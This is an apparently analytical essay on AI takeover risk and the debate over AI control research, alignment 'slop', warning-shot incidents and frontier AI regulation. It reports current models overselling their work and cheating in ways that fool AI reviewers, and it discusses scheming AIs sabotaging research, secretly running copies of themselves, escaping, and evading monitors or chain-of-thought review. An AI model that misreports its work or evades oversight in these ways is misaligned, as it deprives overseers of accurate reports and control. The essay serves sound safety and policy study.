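Under Plan C, the company rushes to build AIs it can hand the work over to, even if the result is a bit "janky". Under Plan D, the small team tries to get useful safety research out of the models and prepare for a handover that might plausibly be safe. Under Plan E, there is so little to work with that the priority is to increase political will.

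Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

He has since joined five other authors in writing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes a version of Plan A that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, because the authors think Plan A is unlikely. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the five authors who gave estimates put the chance of Plan A at only 3% to 15%. All five consider Plan D the most likely path, with estimates between 25% and 50%, including 28% from Greenblatt.

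In the same comparison, Eli Lifland, another author, estimates that Plan D would provide about 200 researcher-years of safety work, against a million under Plan A. Getting from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over would take only about a year. Ten people working throughout that year would supply a twentieth of Plan D's total.

### What it is worth to move from Plan E to Plan D

Greenblatt's numbers allow a rough calculation of what the ten people are worth. The total risk is the chance of each plan multiplied by the risk under that plan, all added together. If some probability moves from Plan E to Plan D and nothing else changes, then:

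fall in total risk = probability moved × (risk under E − risk under D)

In the 2026 comparison, Greenblatt estimates a 45% risk of takeover under Plan D. If a campaign to get worried people into careless companies moved 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D, the total risk would fall by 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

That compares well with more ambitious changes. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan C at about 20%, so moving the same 10 points from D to C would reduce the total by 2.5 points. Moving them from D to A would reduce it by 3.8 points, using his original 7%. He appears to have become less hopeful about Plan A, though, since *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, gives no estimate below 19% for the risk under it. That would make the gain at most 2.6 points. Persuading a few dozen people to take jobs at careless companies also seems much easier than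 negotiating an agreement between the United States and China.

However, the 30-point gap between Plans E and D probably overstates the effect of adding ten people. A company that employs ten worried people and lets them work is likely to differ from a Plan E company in other ways, such as having more reasonable managers. Adding the people without such managers would achieve less. And if several companies are close to the frontier, making one of them safer doesn't make the others safer.

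Greenblatt is also the most optimistic of the authors about muddling through. According to Hamamoto, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives only a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D. That puts the risk at 90%, so Plan E can be at most 10 points worse, and the shift in the example would reduce the risk by at most 1 percentage point. For Plan C, Kokotajlo puts the risk at roughly 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's view has much more reason to work on getting to Plan A, even if Plan A is unlikely.

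### Could the ten get anything done?

Several people who replied to *Ten people on the inside* thought its scenario was too optimistic, although Shlegeris had offered it as a pessimistic one.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complex a big company's systems are and how many constraints the people building them work under. Another commenter agreed, saying that in their experience things at a company tend to be only just working, so a change has to offer enough benefit to justify the risk of breaking them.

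Someone replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. The ten would also work mostly on models used inside the company, where there are no customers to disrupt. Shah then made an exception for monitoring that reviews models' actions afterward. He thought this would still get in some people's way, but probably not much, especially if the company could also use the analysis to learn things it wanted to know. Someone else suggested safeguards that improve the product, such as by catching jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its rules.

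This concession is significant because reviewing what agents have done is the job that Shlegeris thinks ten people could manage. But Shah's objection would still apply to any of the rest of Shlegeris's 40 measures that require other teams to change how they work.

They also disagreed about computing power. An equal share for ten of a company's roughly 1,000 researchers would be 1%. The person who had persuaded Shlegeris to say 3% argued that the ten could get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to give good advice, would be obviously reasonable for other reasons too. Shah also started from 1% but guessed 0.3%, because safety researchers don't usually need as much computing power as people building more capable models, and the company presumably values their work less. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised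 its Superalignment team, a former group working on how to control AI much smarter than humans, before going back on the promise.

Shah did not think this mattered very much, since useful safety work is possible with 0.3%. It may matter more for monitoring. If monitoring adds the 20% overhead OpenAI reported in 2026, a 3% budget would cover monitoring for work that used 15% of the company's computing power, and a 0.3% budget would cover 1.5%. With the smaller budget, the ten would have to use a method that needs less computing power or check a small sample. Lifland also counts a world as Plan D only if developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, so Shah's version of the scenario is closer to Plan E.

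A commenter named Zac thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence of safety staff at such a company. Shah agreed that ten very well-chosen people might achieve something, but he expected ten typical safety researchers to achieve little and saw no reason to assume the company would have the first kind. The response conceded most of this, granting that at least some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy that is unusual, though not unheard of, among people in AI safety. So the number ten is a little misleading, and a campaign to fill these jobs would have to be selective.

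The ten might also not know what is going on. One commenter worried that a company would stop information from passing between teams, in which case the ten would need somebody in every risky project to do the checking for them. Shah replied that this doesn't have to be deliberate, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the organisation works at it. He had already counted this among the reasons that everything useful causes some hassle for others.

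The same commenter raised two further possibilities. The company might decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublemakers and stop hiring them. Or, once AI can do most of the work, a tiny trusted group might run the most advanced project in secret. Such a project is easier to imagine now that models write most of the code at a company like Anthropic. The ten could probably do little about a project they don't know exists, and good safeguards on the company's ordinary systems would help only if the secret project used those systems too.

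Another reply suggested that if conditions were that bad, the ten might not be able to make things go well, but they could look for ways to prevent the very worst outcomes.

### Stay or resign

If a few worried people can make this much difference, it seems they shouldn't leave. A commenter named Scott asked whether the post implied that fewer safety staff should quit leading companies in protest.

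Shlegeris replied that people rarely left mainly in protest. Most of those he had spoken to left because they found the company very unpleasant to work at and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place and one more would add much less. It might still be a good place to do research that other developers could use.

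Zac thought that only one or two people had really resigned over poor safety policies, and that they had not seen staying as viable. Others disputed this. One counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departures, quite strongly by normal professional standards. A former OpenAI employee said they had left partly because they found the leadership untrustworthy, which they did not consider the same as having bad safety policies. They thought it was really hard to know which policies a company should adopt, and that many of the policies that safety advocates had pushed for were valuable mostly as signals of commitment.

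Their reasons for leaving matter because the people who left knew more about their companies than their critics did. If they left because they had tried to make the models safer and couldn't, that is evidence against Shlegeris's scenario. If they left because the work was miserable or because they wanted to do more original research, their leaving is much weaker evidence of what a determined person could achieve. One reply argued that staying was viable for somebody willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and concentrate on getting safeguards ready to install. Another pointed out that even if such a person could do some good, they might do more at a different company.

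One commenter respected the people who leave and thought their departures send a valuable message. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt doubts that ordinary employees can much influence Anthropic's high-stakes decisions by pressuring its leaders, though he thinks empirical evidence could change the leaders' views. That is a reason to stay for employees who can produce such evidence.

For everyone else, the choice depends a lot on the kind of work they want to do. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that a company with little interest in takeover risk is a poor place to produce novel safety research, and that a researcher who wants to do that should probably go elsewhere. He thinks many people should instead try to get existing techniques adopted. At Meta, for example, he said few people were worried about existential risk at the time, but he had found the staff he met reasonable and thought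 somebody doing this work there could be fairly productive.

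## The case that control research misses the main danger or delays a stronger response

Redwood's programme also has critics who are at least as worried about AI takeover as Shlegeris is. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that control research addresses only a small part of the risk. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, makes an argument that doesn't depend on Wentworth's: control research could increase the risk by preventing the small disasters that might frighten people into acting.

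### Work that looks right and is wrong

Nearly all control research is about deliberate deception by the first AI systems powerful enough to transform research. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth accepts that there may be a 2% to 20% chance of such a system scheming successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone solves hard technical problems before a company builds it. Nobody knows how to solve them yet, so the hope is that early AI will.

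Wentworth thinks the most likely disaster starts when a company builds an AI that can speed up research enormously, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The team can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, since a failed test could kill everyone, and all its experience is with much weaker models. The team believes the answer, the company goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late. Because the AI never schemes in this scenario, even perfect safeguards against scheming would not prevent the disaster.

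This failure could happen in many ways. The AI might be sycophantic and make clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. The team might ask it to find the faults in its own proposal and get a reassuring but subtly flawed answer, because convincing a particular group of researchers is much easier than solving the problem. Someone might examine the AI, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and wrongly take this as a reason to trust its research. Or the team might find a real solution, but the company might implement a simplified version that doesn't work.

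One commenter objected that several of these are failures of leadership. If a company's leaders never ask for a solution, or want an alignment team only for appearances, better technical research won't help. Wentworth replied that it can, because in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, companies can apply the knowledge cheaply, regulators can write rules based on it, and mediocre researchers are less likely to fool themselves. That seems right about mature fields, but alignment would have to mature very quickly for the reply to apply.

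Wentworth doesn't think it helps to imagine many small steps between early AI and superintelligence, because each generation would then have to solve the next generation's alignment problems and also get that generation to do the same for its successor.

Wentworth also doubts that lessons from controlling early AI will carry over, and says control researchers mostly don't expect them to. If models become much more capable by thinking for hundreds or thousands of times longer, the written reasoning behind one answer might resemble the records of an entire society. Nobody could read it all, and summarising it accurately would be a research problem in itself. Some part of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned. Wentworth compares this mismatch to a charity whose staff talk constantly about reducing poverty while its work has quite different effects.

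### Why alignment research is hard to check

In July 2026, *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentioned that people had just used an AI model to settle an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. An AI that solves famous problems like this can clearly produce more than slop, and it might seem that such a model could be trusted with alignment too.

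When a commenter raised this in 2025, Wentworth said he expected the same models to produce real breakthroughs where people can verify the answer and slop in alignment. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Correct answers score best when evaluators can check the work, but when they can't, a wrong answer that suits their biases may score higher.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since developed a more detailed version of this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. It argues that the estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

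Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well this evidence applies to the AI they care about. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

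To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 30% and each of the ten papers, taken alone, would halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.04%. If they overlap so much that together they provide only as much evidence as one paper, it falls to about 18%. In that case, the company would be wrong to go ahead even if every paper were sound on its own.

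Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training for human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Some will be errors no person would make, so nobody will think to look for them. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce far more work than people can read carefully. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a wrong idea, as happened to the luminiferous aether that physicists once thought carried light, but a mistake in alignment could go unnoticed until it causes a disaster.

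AI agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them fix known problems such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The result is impressive, though the comparison slightly favors the agents, because it sets their best methods against ideas that people had to get right on the first try. But the researchers chose this task partly because they could use benchmarks set in advance to judge whether a fix worked, and Wentworth is worried about problems that have no such benchmark.

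Greenblatt, a leading advocate of control, has come to accept much of this view. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he complained that AI models oversell their work and skip the difficult parts without saying so, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. Using another AI as a reviewer helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, and runs in which the AI cheated could look better than runs that had achieved more. Fixes he designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another.

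Greenblatt predicts that by about the time AI research is fully automated, the world will be in "Slopolis", where even highly capable AIs do poor work and make it look good. He says his concern is pretty similar to Wentworth's, but he is more optimistic that some employees will notice and that countermeasures will help. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. He thinks it will very likely persist on questions where even experts disagree, because customers put much less pressure on companies to fix it there.

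### Shlegeris's reply and the remaining crux

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he didn't think it showed that control should get less than, say, 20% of all AI safety effort. It seemed like common sense to him to stop early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a huge scale, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. An escaped AI might also make the later danger worse, for example by pushing developers into building a superintelligence they can't control.

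Shlegeris also considers getting useful research out of scheming models to be part of control. Redwood had mostly studied how to stop such models from causing a sudden catastrophe, because that was technically simpler, but he hoped to do more work on getting research out of them. This answers the objection that control is only about keeping early AI from killing people, but not the objection about slop, because he doesn't count getting good research out of models that *aren't* scheming as control, though he would like people to work on it.

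Shlegeris and Wentworth tested their disagreement on a small case, a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. Shlegeris thought a model would have trouble lying about it consistently if it had to explain its reasoning and then answer a reworded version. Wentworth replied that a good lie would probably be a mistake that an expert could easily make, rather than a random number, and the model could make it both times. A model trained on human approval might even give the experts' usual wrong answer without any intention to deceive. Another commenter pointed out that the company needn't catch every lie, because one suspicious case gives it something to investigate. That helps a lot against a model that lies deliberately, but much less when the company and the model make the same mistake.

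Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their crux but had never really argued about it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Shlegeris thinks it is crazy to be relaxed about huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann scheming against people. Wentworth suggests several ways that situation might be avoided: the AIs that matter most might arrive before there are huge numbers of them, they might not scheme, they might fail to cooperate with each other, or reading their chain of thought might still be enough to catch them. Relying on chain of thought looks less promising now that Kaplan has acknowledged that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

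Shlegeris and Wentworth agree that the problems can combine. Shlegeris said slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming, and Wentworth essentially replied that they probably won't scheme competently enough for scheming to be the main issue.

Some commenters thought Wentworth was asking too much of early AI. They suggested that it could help people build successors at least as trustworthy as humans and capable enough to take over safety research, rather than solve the problem of superintelligence. A skeptic replied that even this easier target would require new research ideas, which are among the hardest things to check.

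The skeptic also worried that companies would use any technique for getting work out of untrustworthy AIs to build superintelligence faster. Shlegeris granted that this might be right, but said the objection applies to nearly every plan that doesn't include a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. One possible answer is that a scheming AI would find it easier to sabotage safety research than capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure. If so, preventing sabotage would help safety more than capabilities.

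### The two-phase model

One commenter liked Wentworth's picture but wanted it to have numbers, and came to the opposite conclusion. In this model, humanity has to survive an early phase, in which scheming is the danger, and then a late phase with superintelligence:

chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − late risk)

The commenter assumed an early risk of 10% and a late risk of 99%, so the chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk to 5%, the chance of survival rises to 0.95%. If a billion spent on alignment instead cuts the late risk to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. The gain from alignment is 18 times as large, which seems to support Wentworth's argument.

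The commenter concluded that people should spend billions on both. Even the smaller gain, 0.05 percentage points, would save about 4 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people, at $250 per life. This is a good argument against the view that control research is worthless, but it is less useful to a researcher who has one career and must choose between the two.

The commenter's figures rest on the assumption that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever phase it goes to. If the risk in a phase is r, the odds of surviving it are (1 − r) to r. Doubling them gives 2(1 − r) to r, which makes the new chance of surviving that phase 2(1 − r)/(2 − r). So the money multiplies the chance of surviving the phase, and the overall chance too, by:

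2 / (2 − r)

Money does more good in the riskier phase, so control becomes the better investment when the early risk is higher than the late risk.

| Early risk | Late risk | Survival now | After doubling the early odds (control) | After doubling the late odds (alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 44% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 10% | 63% | 74% | 66% |

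Even if the risk from early scheming is 20%, the top of Wentworth's range, control is the higher priority only if the late risk from superintelligence is below 20%. Shlegeris could therefore be right that scheming is a serious problem but wrong about priorities if superintelligence is anywhere near as dangerous as Wentworth thinks. Greenblatt is also worried about the late risk, and thinks that getting the risk of takeover from vastly superhuman AI below even 30% would require large advances in alignment.

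The strongest argument for control research in this model is that it may be easier to make progress on. If a billion dollars of alignment research improved the late odds by only 5%, instead of doubling them, control and alignment would come out about even in the first row. Wentworth says humanity has no idea how to solve the technical problems of superintelligence, so a figure that low isn't absurd. But with an early risk of 10%, even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only from 0.9% to 1%.

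The model also treats the phases as separate, and they probably aren't. If control stops an AI from sabotaging alignment research, it makes the late phase safer too. To match the alignment spending in the first row, control would have to nearly double the chance of surviving that phase, from 1% to about 1.9%. But control could also make the late phase more dangerous. If it lowered the chance of surviving that phase from 1% to less than about 0.95%, it would do more harm than good. Kulveit thinks something like this could happen.

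### Small disasters as warnings

A warning incident is a harmful or alarming act by an AI system, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a stronger response. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), Kulveit argues that control could prevent too many of these incidents. He expects AI accidents of every size, from trivial ones to the end of humanity, with no big gap in between. Control would stop many of the small and medium-sized accidents, but it might not stop the largest, which would come from more capable and sneakier systems. If people learn mainly from accidents, they would then have learned less by the time the worst ones happen.

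Kulveit compares this to aviation, where people in the field often knew about a hazard but governments didn't act until people died. Some companies would fix the problem and others wouldn't, until an accident made safety a matter of public regulation. He would accept even a clumsy public response to an AI accident, because it might be good enough. He would also rather have the accidents happen while the systems causing them are less smart.

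A commenter on Wentworth's post raised the same worry with Shlegeris. He answered that it applies to alignment research too, since well-aligned models also cause fewer small disasters. He's right that nobody would normally want to make AI worse to scare people. But the commenter thought that much alignment research probably also makes progress on the underlying problem, whereas control is a stopgap that might buy time to solve it or might hide it until it is too late.

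### Whether catching the attempt is enough

Greenblatt told Kulveit that this was "a live concern", but he doubted that control does more harm than good. Looking for AIs doing bad things should normally turn up more evidence of danger, and it would be surprising if the best way to get that evidence were to avoid looking and let the AIs succeed.

Kulveit's argument works only if there are incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carry little risk of takeover. The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was a fairly weak AI that escapes and does obvious damage while trying to gain power, but has almost no chance of succeeding. He thought this was unlikely, because a sensible AI would wait until it had a decent chance.

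He expected a scheming AI to do quieter things, such as sabotaging research or secretly running a copy of itself inside the company. People would react about as strongly to news that the company had caught an AI trying this as to news that the AI had succeeded. Without safeguards, the company might never find out.

Kulveit replied with the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which unsettled users in early 2023 with threats and declarations of love. Sydney spooked people outside the AI companies, and a few even wanted to free it. Kulveit guessed that good control measures would have prevented all of this. He thought hiding is harder than Greenblatt assumes, so even quite smart AIs would slip up and leave visible damage. With control in place, he argued, the attempts that got through would be cleverer and harder to notice.

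Greenblatt wasn't persuaded. He thought almost any competent effort to manage the chatbot's behaviour would have prevented the Sydney incident, so it is weak evidence about control in particular. He also didn't think the incident had done much to change how society treated AI. Another participant doubted that people would respond to strange AI behaviour at all, and expected a strong reaction only once many were losing their jobs.

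The Sydney case is weak evidence for Kulveit, but his point about who finds out is stronger. Greenblatt's "we caught the AI" meant that the AI company had caught it. Kulveit said he didn't expect any company to shut down after discovering that its new model had gone rogue internally, and Shlegeris is also pessimistic about this. If a caught attempt and a completed one would affect the company almost equally, that may be because neither would affect it much.

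By July 2026, Greenblatt himself was saying, according to CNAS, that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, while incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden. The Hugging Face attack that month harmed another company, became public, and helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. Yet *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the attack was new. Whether an incident works as a warning seems to depend a lot on who hears about it and when, as well as on how much harm it does.

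Kulveit's argument is therefore more an objection to secrecy than to control. If companies had to report the attempts they caught, or embedded evaluators were free to report them, a thwarted attempt could warn outsiders without anyone getting hurt. CNAS wants mandatory reporting that covers internal models. Without that or a similar requirement, control may well keep some useful warnings from the public.

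Even then, Kulveit's argument would be a reason against preventing some incidents, but not all of them. A commenter asked whether he would also favour publishing the weights of an AI able to acquire money and power by itself, since this ought to produce even more warnings than a few escapes. The commenter thought publishing them would kill many people and make slowing down nearly impossible. Kulveit could reply that he only wants warnings from AIs too weak to gain any real power, but then he would have good reason to want control for the stronger ones.

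Greenblatt also said he would be much less excited about control if evidence of risk were its only benefit. If an AI secretly took over a large share of a company's computing power, ongoing alignment research wouldn't save the company, and there might be no public accident to learn from. Kulveit is less hopeful about getting useful alignment work from scheming AIs. He also expects AIs to gain a lot of influence over a company's staff through ordinary conversations, which he thinks would be hard to evaluate, so he suspects the more important line of defence is between the AI companies and the rest of the world.

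### Making the race look acceptable

Some critics make the more political charge that visible safety work makes it look acceptable for companies to keep racing. A respected safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and win over lawmakers. Staff may also feel they are a force for good if the company spends real money on safety and the effects show up in its products, even when safety never changes a major decision. In one of Wentworth's variations, a company's leaders ask for alignment research mainly to "safetywash" a superintelligence project they have already decided on.

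Control research is especially open to the charge that it delays a stronger response, because a company that doesn't want to stop would be very happy to hear that it can use a misaligned model safely.

The best answer to the objection that safety staff make a company look respectable is that the company would probably race anyway. If they left, the same models would still exist, with fewer safeguards and fewer people able to recognise danger. A team of ten quietly running a monitoring system also adds much less to a company's respectability than its chief executive's essays do.

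Safety researchers can damage a company's reputation too. Greenblatt has written that Anthropic's reports on two of its models would lead readers to expect much better behaviour than he saw when using them. In making the case for control, he and Shlegeris also wrote that it won't be enough for wildly superintelligent AI and that companies should hold off on building such systems while weaker ones can do the critical work.

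This answer is much less convincing where a company, or a government regulating it, might otherwise have stopped development. Reassurance could then lead them to continue when they should stop. Researchers can reduce that danger by saying publicly what their safeguards can't do, but a company can still quote the encouraging parts. Outside researchers are probably freer than the company's own staff to object when that happens.

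A related argument is that safety research can help reckless companies win. The post *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt the safeguards researchers recommend, and doing so will slow them down. Investors will then favour reckless companies, whose better models will also help them build the next ones faster. As a result, the post concludes, the leading company will be more reckless than it would have been without the research.

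The post's author thinks the claim that caution slows companies down may be the weakest step in the argument. Some control research weakens that claim by looking for safeguards that take almost no money or time. Reckless companies have little reason to refuse such safeguards, and cautious ones lose little of their lead by adopting them. The argument is stronger against research showing that safety requires something slow or expensive, such as months of extra testing. The author proposes putting more money and people into policy work, so that governments make every company meet the same standards.

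## The case that developers must be made to stop by law

A well-meaning company can still misjudge the danger, and safety researchers inside a careless company can't order it to stop. Some people conclude that outsiders need the legal power to check what developers do and to stop them. Amodei agrees, even though he thinks a careful company does good by staying at the frontier. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz finds conclusive. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

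Supporters of this view want very different laws. The milder laws would let development continue but require developers to accept tests, audits and waiting periods, and an agency could block a model that looks too dangerous. The stronger laws would ban some kinds of AI outright, or halt development until a regulator has its rules ready. The milder laws work only if somebody can detect the danger in time. The stronger laws depend less on testing, but they would also stop models that would have turned out to be safe.

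### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. Both require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which asks them to write a framework and follow it. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, but that wouldn't stop a developer from training the next one.

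These laws give a company's promises some legal force, but the company still writes them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators increasingly rely on safety frameworks to hold companies to account. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and use a different one "for real".

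Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because it was not yet clear what form the risks would take, and a stricter law might have missed the worst of them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

### Amodei's five principles

The November essay proposes five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The law would set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas. Companies that followed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

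Developers would have to assess risks earlier than they usually do now. They would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they began training a new frontier model and when they began using it in-house, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents. An assessment at the start of in-house use would have covered the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face attack.

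Testing and auditing would become compulsory too. Government agencies or licensed private testers would look for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, the regulator could follow a clear procedure to block a model's release, internal use or training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In June, Amodei had asked only for the power to block or deter deployment, and compared it to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Extending that power to training and internal use would let an outsider impose almost any of the drastic measures that companies now choose for themselves.

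But the regulator would need tests good enough to justify such an order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and will probably take years to develop. Amodei's plan has the same problem. Mowshowitz adds that the big developers already test their models and bring in outside testers, so he wants Anthropic to explain how a law would make the results matter.

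Every frontier developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried a voluntary version of this, with mixed results.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that AI will help people build new models, but wants to prevent a model from building its successor without human involvement. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. This would give researchers time to study the new model before it could influence its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

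The cost of waiting depends on how good the new model is at research. Suppose it would make research *s* times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of *w* days, the developer can carry on with the old model, so it loses:

w × (1 − 1/s) days of progress

With a 90-day wait, the developer loses 18 days if the new model would speed up research by a quarter, 45 days if it would double the speed, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The limit therefore delays developers little while AI is only a modest help and much more when progress is about to accelerate sharply, which is roughly how a speed limit should work. The exemption could weaken the limit, though, because a lot of work makes models both safer and more capable, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to call it safety work.

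Amodei's last principle is pacing, under which a regulator could block the training or deployment of any model above a certain level of capability unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency. Leaving them to an agency is reasonable, given how much OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about measuring capability, but it postpones the hardest decision in the plan.

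### How embedded evaluators work in practice

A regulator that depends on a company's own reports can't easily tell when the company has left something out. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. Amodei gave them three jobs in September: checking whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of both its models and the processes that train them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

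Amodei and Altman promised evaluators employee-like access on September 12. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

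Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on October 15. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme, is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo's terms make the clearest comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
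| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can ask for others |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Internal Slack, and anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| **Publishing** | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

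Anthropic's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised. METR has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The company's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the part of a risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

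OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is useful but narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all of this work but notes that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve individual team members.

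Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what it was. Staff may be wary of talking, since OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

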